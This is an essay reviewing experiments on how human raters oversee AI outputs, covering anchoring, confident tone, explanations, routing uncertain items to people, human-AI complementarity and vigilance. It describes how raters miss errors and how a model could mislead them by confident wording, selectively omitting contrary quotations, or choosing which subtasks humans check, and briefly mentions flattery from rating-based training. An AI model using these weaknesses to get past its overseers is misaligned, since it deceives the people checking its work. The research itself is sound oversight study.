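One way to keep annotators from deferring to a model is to hide its label until they have chosen their own, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did when classifying speakers from text. Replacing the annotator with another model doesn't obviously help. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on one set of items fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the input included a wrong earlier label along with other information about the item.

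### Confident wording

An answer's tone can influence raters even when, like the historian with the warfarin question, they compare two finished answers and see no suggested verdict. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and others scored its quality or its assertiveness. The researchers then checked a sample for errors themselves.

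Crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded confident. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal style, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Overall quality scores had a similar weakness. A factual error lowered an answer's score much less than a refusal to answer did. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, which is high, although good answers may sound more assertive for good reasons. Llama 2, a model trained on large amounts of human preference data, was also more assertive than other models with the same quality scores. That is only a hint that training on ratings makes models sound surer of themselves, since the models differed in many other ways. (How training can produce flattery and other ways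 of winning approval is the subject of a later section.)

The study's main weakness is that Hosking and colleagues acted as the experts whose judgments served as the answer key, which they acknowledge wasn't strictly unbiased. The models are also several generations old, and nobody seems to have directly replicated the study with human raters. I expect the basic effect to persist, because checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a confident tone, but its size today is unknown.

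### Does the AI label matter?

If people defer to AI because it is AI, they should treat the same advice differently when it comes from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grader. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was very easy to work out.

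When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI system had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this distance by 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

In an interview for Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explained the asymmetry by saying that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the graders' ability only after they had graded the work, and they rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. Younger teachers and those who felt confident with technology seemed more likely to let a harsh AI grade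 stand, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

The AI label also appears to have had a smaller effect than the proposed grade. Even teachers who thought the harsh grade came from a colleague gave grades well below the 8 that the student had earned, although they could see the marked answers. The study had no group that saw no proposed grade, so we can't tell exactly how much of this was anchoring. But together with Schroeder's result, it suggests that telling raters where a suggestion came from won't do much to stop them following it.

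*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflected the users' expectations more than the models' performance.

There is also good evidence that experts sometimes give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and found no average improvement in their performance. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own opinions, even though two readings of the same scan tend to share errors.

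Recchia's participants are probably a better guide than radiologists to what happens when a rater judges a model that knows much more than they do. Radiologists can use years of training and their own reading of the scan to check the machine's, while Recchia's participants had very little with which to check what GPT-4 said about surgery or Lojban.

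## Which interfaces help people check a model's answer?

An obvious way to help people like Recchia's participants is to have the model explain its answers. If a chatbot says that daily paracetamol is safe with warfarin, it can also say why, and a rater who notices a gap in the reasoning can reject the answer. Researchers in explainable AI have done a lot of work on building systems that give reasons for their outputs.

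In early studies, people who saw a model's reasons along with its recommendations usually made better decisions than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in these studies were more accurate, often much more accurate, than the people they helped. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model 75%. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their scores, even an explanation they didn't understand.

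Bansal and colleagues therefore tested explanations with a model that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence, an estimate of how likely it was to be right. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% without the highlights and 88% with them, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks. The explanations tended to make people accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

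*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers gave 80 crowd workers claims that other people had written to fool readers. Half of the claims were false. ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote a paragraph saying whether the claim was true or false and why. One group of workers saw only the claims, and the others also saw the passages, the explanation, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for each side.

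| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people did about equally well with explanations (74%) and with passages (73%), but they took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people who read its explanations would have done slightly better by copying its verdicts. When ChatGPT was wrong, these readers did worse than people who saw only the claim. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it included quotations, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it.

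People who did catch a wrong explanation often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim about where a man had died and been buried, then gave details that implied it was true. Better models presumably contradict themselves less, so people would have this clue less often.

Seeing arguments for both sides made people less likely to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong, but also less accurate when it was right. They had to choose between two arguments, and ChatGPT could produce a good argument for a false claim by making up a fact. *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that crowd workers also followed wrong labels from a language model, although they reported less confidence when they did.

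### Explanations that a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI tells you that a maze has a way out. If it tells you nothing else, you can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze yourself. If it draws the route, you can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution can take an enormous search but checking a proposed one is quick.

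Most of the explanations that researchers have tested instead show people which parts of the input influenced the model. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise for the special effects. The highlight may accurately show how the model reached its answer, and it could help an engineer fix the model. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, and you only find that out by reading to the end.

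Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. One was Bowman's experiment with short stories, where participants could check quotations against the text. People and AI together did better than either alone in only three of the other 24 results, and in those three they also did so when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, presumably knowing how each experiment had turned out.

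An explanation can also prove less than it seems to. If a drawn route crosses a wall, that route fails, but there may still be another way out. A valid route to one of three exits doesn't show that this exit is the nearest, because you would need to see the shortest routes to the other two as well. Checking an explanation also requires knowing the rules that a correct answer must follow. Everybody knows that a route can't cross a wall, but medicine and law have rules that most raters have never learned.

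On the warfarin question, the reason "doctors recommend paracetamol for people on warfarin" is true but unhelpful, because it doesn't address taking paracetamol every day. A sentence from a medical guideline about regular use would be far more useful to the historian, as long as they trust and understand the guideline.

### When checking is worth the effort

Even a verifiable explanation doesn't help people who don't use it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think people make a rough choice, often without noticing, between accepting the AI's answer and doing the work of checking it. If so, explanations should help when they make checking much easier, and otherwise make little difference.

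Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the AI also highlighted its route. The highlighting made no difference in small mazes, since people could easily see the way out. It also didn't help in medium-sized mazes, where the researchers had expected it to. When the AI wrote out its route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people followed its mistakes about as often as when it gave no explanation. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

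A small calculation shows how these results fit together. Suppose a correct answer earns 50 cents and your time is worth 20 cents a minute, which is roughly what the study paid. Accepting the AI's answer earns 0.8 × 50 = 40 cents on average. If you can solve a large maze in one minute, doing it yourself earns 50 − 20 = 30 cents, so you are better off trusting the AI. You could also check the highlighted route and solve the maze only if the route crosses a wall. That happens one time in five, and each time you gain 50 cents for a minute's work, so the extra earnings per maze, before the cost of checking, are

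0.2 × (50 − 20) = 6 cents

Checking is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 18 seconds. Tracing a coloured line might take ten seconds, while matching a long list of directions to the maze would take longer. At one cent a maze, there would be no point in checking at all. A rater might not check an answer about warfarin for the same reason. After finding an error, the rater still has to work out which answer is right, and that may take longer than the job allows.

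Wrong suggestions were easier to spot in the mazes than in most real tasks, because the researchers made sure that each one came with a route that visibly crossed a wall. In one version, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. So people will reject an answer when they can see that it is wrong, but the errors in a chatbot's explanation are often harder to see.

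### Making people think first

Another approach keeps the explanation the same but makes people slow down. Doctors sometimes do this with checklists or a deliberate pause before a diagnosis, and psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three of them on people receiving AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In one design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

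The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. Most of them had help from a simulated AI, which failed to recognise the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals and picked another. On those meals, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away found it 8% of the time and followed the AI's wrong choice 64% of the time. People who used the forcing designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time and followed the wrong choice 48% of the time.

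Forcing helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than they would have without its advice. Across all the meals, they found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, which implies that they did somewhat worse with forcing when the AI was right. The radiologists in Fogliato's study had a similar problem when they recorded their own judgement first.

The participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex and liked them slightly less on average, though the difference in liking could be chance. The more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its rating interface by asking raters which one they preferred could therefore easily pick the one that makes them most likely to accept wrong answers. People who enjoy difficult thinking benefited most from forcing. When the AI was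 wrong, their accuracy on the full task of choosing both ingredients rose from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Making people wait 30 seconds before they see a model's answer gives them time to make their own guess, which anyone can do when asked which food on a plate has the most carbohydrate. The wait probably won't help a historian who knows nothing about warfarin check an answer about the drug.

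### Sending the doubtful answers to people

Jain and colleagues looked for ways to help human raters check claims. On the 1,918 sentences in their fact-checking study, the AI rater scored 87.7% and individual human raters scored 75.1%. The researchers then looked for the sentences on which people still did better, though given those scores a developer might reasonably have dropped the human raters.

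The AI rater splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They measured the rater's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. When that share was 62% or less, people rated the sentence. Otherwise, the AI's verdict stood.

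The researchers used a 62% cut-off, which sent 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Combining the two raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones, although other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

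Routing of this kind can't catch mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The published percentages imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong. On roughly 125 of those, its confidence was above the cut-off, so its verdict stood. Even with perfect raters, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI's research could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. It could easily have made people's verdicts worse, because the AI's own verdicts on those sentences were less accurate than theirs. The researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help from the AI. Eight saw different parts of its output, such as its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict or confidence. The last group saw two full write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts,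 a simple form of debate. All the raters could search the web themselves.

In a talk given while the work was under way, Bridgers (2024), *Scalable Oversight*, explained why the team looked separately at sentences where the AI's verdict was right and where it was wrong, rather than judging a display by its average score. An assistant can raise overall accuracy and still, when it is wrong, make people less accurate than they would have been on their own.

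| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% isn't a published figure. It follows from the other two in its row.

Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that reliably raised raters' overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but also led raters to accept its mistakes, even when the display included the AI's confidence. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance. This happened even though the screen warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading.

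Neither search results without the selected quotations nor the opposing write-ups made much difference. The write-ups contained twice as much text as any other display, so people may have stopped reading, and the AI had no training in arguing for both sides. Jain and colleagues think the write-ups could be made much better.

Whether a verdict is worth showing depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with showing quotations alone, adding the reasoning and verdicts raised scores by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered them by about 19 when it was wrong. If those effects held for other sentences, people would do better with the fuller display once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Si's figures for explanations and passages give a similar break-even point, about 70%. But as the AI's accuracy rises above that level, there is less reason to involve people. With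 an AI that was right 90% of the time, people using the fuller display would score about 82%, so the developer would do better to take the AI's verdicts directly.

The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but this didn't stop over-reliance on the AI. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus, while raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes. This result may differ from the maze study's because anyone who looks hard enough at a bad route will find the wall, whereas someone who works harder at a fact-check may just read the AI's argument more carefully.

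Every form of help also made raters slower than working unaided, and those who saw the quotations were among the slowest, perhaps because they opened the linked pages.

### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues ran the display with quotations again to get enough ratings for a majority vote. This time the majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these majority votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when unaided raters judged the doubtful sentences.

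Some of that last improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. This looks likely from the results of a third round, in which unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Sending the doubtful sentences to unaided raters brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference. Verdicts with confidence scores made raters less accurate, and the full display lowered accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

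Practised raters without help (74.1%) scored about the same as the earlier raters with quotations (73.3%). The quotations may mainly have given newcomers what experienced fact-checkers can find for themselves, or the weaker raters may have stopped taking part. Either way, a company whose raters check facts every day shouldn't assume they will benefit from a display that helped beginners, and it would need to test the display again as they improve.

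We also don't know how far these results apply outside fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) still treats as an open question whether people and AI together can outperform either alone on realistic tasks. Researchers who developed this agenda at Google DeepMind have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to spend its first six months building better judges, which may be people, AI systems or a mixture.

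### What the quotations leave out

Quotations work well for fact-checking because somebody has usually written the answer down in words a rater can understand. This is much less true of other things that overseers might have to judge. When Anthropic's models solved their black-hole problems, there was no web page to quote. The best evidence that the solutions were right was the solutions themselves, which a typical rater couldn't follow.

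Even on the ordinary factual questions in Si's experiment, the ten passages contained everything needed to judge a claim only 81.5% of the time, and people did worse when something was missing. Readers can also misjudge what they are shown. One participant, checking a claim that the Bee Gees had gone on tour eleven times, reported finding only a couple of tours in the passages and judged the claim true. The participant could also see ChatGPT's explanation, which named nine tours and correctly rejected the claim.

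A selection of genuine quotations can also mislead. Jain and colleagues used a program to check that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so the AI couldn't invent one. But the program couldn't detect whether the AI had left out a quotation that contradicted its answer. For the warfarin question, an AI could show the historian three real pages that recommend paracetamol over aspirin and omit the page about daily use.

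It is somewhat reassuring that the raters did no worse on sentences the AI got wrong, because the quotations they saw for those sentences came from a run that had itself reached the wrong verdict and were probably often poorly chosen. But the AI had learned to choose quotations by imitating trained human fact-checkers. A reward model based on those fact-checkers' preferences helped pick which write-up the raters saw, but nobody had trained the AI to persuade the raters. (A later section looks at models that have learned to select evidence for its effect on the reader.) The raters could also run their own searches, so they never had to depend entirely on the AI's selection. The historian could search too, but would first have to realise that the question was about taking paracetamol every day.

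## Can a person and a model judge better together than either alone?

Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers and AI rater were more accurate together than either was alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. It converted every difference into standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. For accuracy alone, using only the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

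The result depended a lot on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

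Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations, so someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would replace some of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. This is a problem for oversight of very capable models, where the AI is better at the task than the person.

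Recchia and colleagues point out that the pooled studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. Later evidence doesn't support reading this as a sign that newer systems were easier to work with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the pooled analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Only a minority of the 420 papers they included had measured the AI alone. In those experiments, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular one.

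### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

People can correct a model only on questions where they are right and it is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of such questions the opportunity. They call the share where people are wrong and the model is right the risk. In their data, the model was right on 65.3% of questions and people on 62.5%, which broke down like this:

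| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Now imagine a router, a rule that decides for each question whether to use the person's answer or the model's. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either side had it, and its accuracy is the ceiling for any method that chooses between the two:

ceiling = model accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

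That is 12.7 points better than the model. In general, a perfect router beats the better of the person and the model by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

People were right on only about 37% of the questions the model got wrong, presumably because hard questions tend to be hard for everyone. If people and the model had made unrelated mistakes, people would have been right on 62.5% of those questions. The opportunity would then have been 21.7%, and the ceiling would have been higher.

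A real router makes mistakes of its own. If it uses people's answers on a share a of the opportunity and a share b of the risk, its gain over the model is

a × opportunity − b × risk

Using people's answers for everything makes both shares 1 and lowers accuracy by 2.8 points. A router that uses people's answers on half of the opportunity improves accuracy only if it uses them on less than 41% of the risk.

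That margin would shrink quickly as models improve if people kept correcting 36.7% of the model's mistakes and missing about 24% of the questions it gets right, as they did here.

| Model accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Most of the risk a router can take if it finds half the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 41% |
| 80% | 7.3% | 19.0% | 19% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 21.4% | 9% |
| 95% | 1.8% | 22.5% | 4% |
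| 99% | 0.4% | 23.5% | 1% |

Even this is optimistic, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably ones that people find hard too. Once people can't correct any of them, a person and the model together can't be more accurate than the model alone. Using the person's answer then either changes nothing or lowers accuracy.

### Help on safety-relevant tasks

Shi and colleagues got these figures from 3,957 questions of the kind that overseers might face. For some, raters decided whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction. For others, they judged whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously in a transcript, or whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive. Other questions covered facts, customs, reasoning, bias, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The study used judgements from 416 online raters. Three of them answered each question in each condition,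 and their most common answer counted as the human one. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are weaker than the best models available now.

The researchers kept only tasks on which a model scored below 70% in a trial run, since nobody can add much to a model that is nearly always right. They rejected tasks most often because the model already did too well. On one that involved finding backdoors in computer code, it scored 95.8%. The 12.7% opportunity is therefore probably larger than it would be on oversight tasks in general.

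On the tasks they kept, people were right in some cases where Sonnet was wrong. Among robot instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 dangerous ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two dangerous ones that people accepted. People also correctly judged 31 honest reports from a trading agent that Sonnet called deceptive. People complemented Sonnet better than a second model, Gemini, did. On the questions set aside for testing, a perfect router would have reached 79.1% accuracy by choosing between Sonnet and people, and 74.9% by choosing between Sonnet and Gemini, even though people were less accurate overall than either model.

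The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification but no indication of how confident Sonnet was in it. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to the rater, and combined the results into a final answer for the rater to review.

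| Human accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers, where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks, where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The candidate answers barely changed people's overall accuracy, and the subtasks raised it slightly. With either kind of help, people corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes, but they made up for it by agreeing more often when the models were right. With subtasks, the opportunity fell from 13.2% to about 8%, which lowered the ceiling from 76.6% to about 71%. The subtasks therefore made people much less useful as a check on Gemini, despite the small gain in accuracy.

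In one case, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". It chose "statistically less likely", which assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information. All three unassisted raters called this reply deceptive. Three other raters saw a list of candidate answers that included both verdicts, with a reason for each, and two of them decided the reply was honest. In other deception questions where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the list contained the right one, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time.

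The comparison between assisted and unassisted raters is observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. On the robot tasks, for example, 11 people worked without help and 43 worked with subtasks. The assistants also had no web search, while the models whose accuracy the researchers measured on factual and cultural questions did. This probably explains part of the 26-point drop in accuracy when raters saw candidate answers to the factual questions. Still, a fall of about 15 points on the model's mistakes is in line with what Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues found when people saw a model's verdict.

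### Choosing when to ask a person

Having raters work without the model preserves the chance to do better than either alone, but someone still has to find the questions where the raters are right and the model is wrong. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human or AI answers. For each, they used the routing rule that had done best on the test questions, which makes the results look better than they should. The routers still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

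Some combinations of people and a model did slightly better than the model alone. One simple rule chose between Sonnet and unassisted raters according to which gave more consistent answers. Across all the test questions, it raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. That is a real gain, but a rule that made the best choice every time would have gained about 12 points.

The main problem is that a model's confidence is a poor guide to when it is wrong. If you pick one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the human raters was an even weaker signal, at 64% on the same measure. Adjusting the confidence scores so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time doesn't necessarily help, because the questions can stay in much the same order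 from least to most confident.

Routing by confidence misses the model's confident mistakes, as in Jain and colleagues' study. On 39 dangerous robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the consistency rule kept that answer even though the human raters had the right one. Routing can also fail when the model is unsure. It might well pass a question about daily paracetamol to the historian who rates the warfarin answers, but the historian wouldn't know the answer either.

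Another approach is to guess from the question whether a person or the AI will do better. The researchers gave a language model a list of things people are good at, such as spotting emotional manipulation, and asked it to choose between the two for each question. On average, this method did no better than sending every question to the AI. The list came from an earlier study with other tasks, so people's advantages may not carry over well from one kind of question to another.

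### Splitting up the work

In that earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu and colleagues compared people with GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions, ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of raters 49.9%, and the opportunity was only 8.9%. The best router reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to establish such a gain, and the researchers estimated that it had about a one-in-twenty chance of detecting one of that size.

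They also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had got right. Where it was wrong, people did about 5 points better, which could be chance. In Shi's study, by contrast, people did much worse on the model's mistakes. Neither study found that this sort of help reliably makes people better at catching the model's mistakes.

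The other kind of help was decomposition, where GPT-5-mini broke each question into subtasks and passed the ones it was unsure about to a person. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions that needed a web search, but it didn't change on deception. When a conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so the raters never got to judge that.

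This part of the study included few deception questions, so the lack of any change isn't strong evidence by itself. But the way the method failed is worrying, because the model that chooses the subtasks also chooses what the person checks. On the warfarin question, the model could ask the historian whether doctors prefer paracetamol to aspirin, and whether paracetamol thins the blood by itself. The historian could answer both correctly and still approve the wrong advice, because neither subtask covers taking paracetamol every day. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. Their raters still corrected fewer of Gemini's mistakes, partly because Gemini often left them little to do. On the cultural questions, it had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

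Other ways of splitting the work look more promising. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they can't say whether the division was the cause.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* gives an early example from OpenAI. A critic based on GPT-4 wrote comments on code, and contractors could delete, edit or add to them. Contractors working with the critic found more of the serious problems than contractors working alone. These teams found no more than the critic did alone, but they reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Making the critic more selective also reduced its false alarms, but it then missed more real bugs. The teams balanced the two better than the critic did at any setting.

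This probably worked because the contractors could reject a false complaint by checking one claim about a few lines of code, which is easier than searching the whole program for a subtle bug. They also had a median of five years' experience with the programming language. They could do less about bugs that the critic hadn't mentioned, and they seldom added comments of their own.

The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged one of these answers, a second contractor who read its criticism substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without criticism, second contractors gave poor ratings to only 6% of answers rated flawless. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the critic chose the answers in the first group, and a convincing but false criticism could also lower a rating. The researchers didn't test whether better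 ratings led to a better model, which would have been expensive.

### Letting the model decide when it is sure

Jain and colleagues used their AI rater's judgments when its confidence was high and sent the remaining cases to people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) worked out where to set that confidence threshold. About 1,500 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

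Let x be the probability on the screen and V(x) the share of people's answers that are right when they see it. Simply following the model gives an accuracy of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The model should therefore decide whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

When the model was completely unsure, at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so it made sense to ask them. They beat the model whenever its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow the model.

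The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the model's estimate | 72.3% |
| The model | 73.3% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the model worked better than having either judge all of them. With this division, showing people the model's estimate added almost nothing, because they saw it only when the model was very uncertain.

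These participants followed the model too little, while Shi's seem to have followed it too much. This may be because these participants saw only a number, with no argument, and learned the right answer after every statement. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most of the loss came from people trusting their own research too much, and only a small part from distrust of the AI. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true.

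GPT-4o is now an old model, so the researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They recalculated the results for a sample of 5,000 statements rather than running the experiment again. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability in the same way whichever model it came from.

| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
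|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the model's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division between them | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still judge about one statement in seven, but they would raise accuracy by less than half a point. Most of those statements would be near the edge of the range where people beat the model. Giving people the final say on every statement would now lower accuracy by more than three points.

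The answer key may make Sol look worse than it is. The researchers checked 20 of its supposed errors and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12. They also needed the key to set the confidence cutoff, because they used it to measure how often the model was right at each level of confidence and how often people were. A developer can get an answer key for claims about Wikipedia, but not for a new result about black holes.

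## Can people keep catching errors when errors are rare?

Someone who oversees a good model sees mostly good work. For example, a programmer supervising a coding agent might approve dozens of harmless commands before the agent tries to delete the wrong folder. People are bad at noticing such rare problems, and psychologists have studied why since the Second World War.

### The vigilance decrement

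During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips made by German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research that followed.

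Mackworth devised a simpler version of the job, the clock test. People watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. In his 1948 results, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later researchers found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. At least half the drop usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

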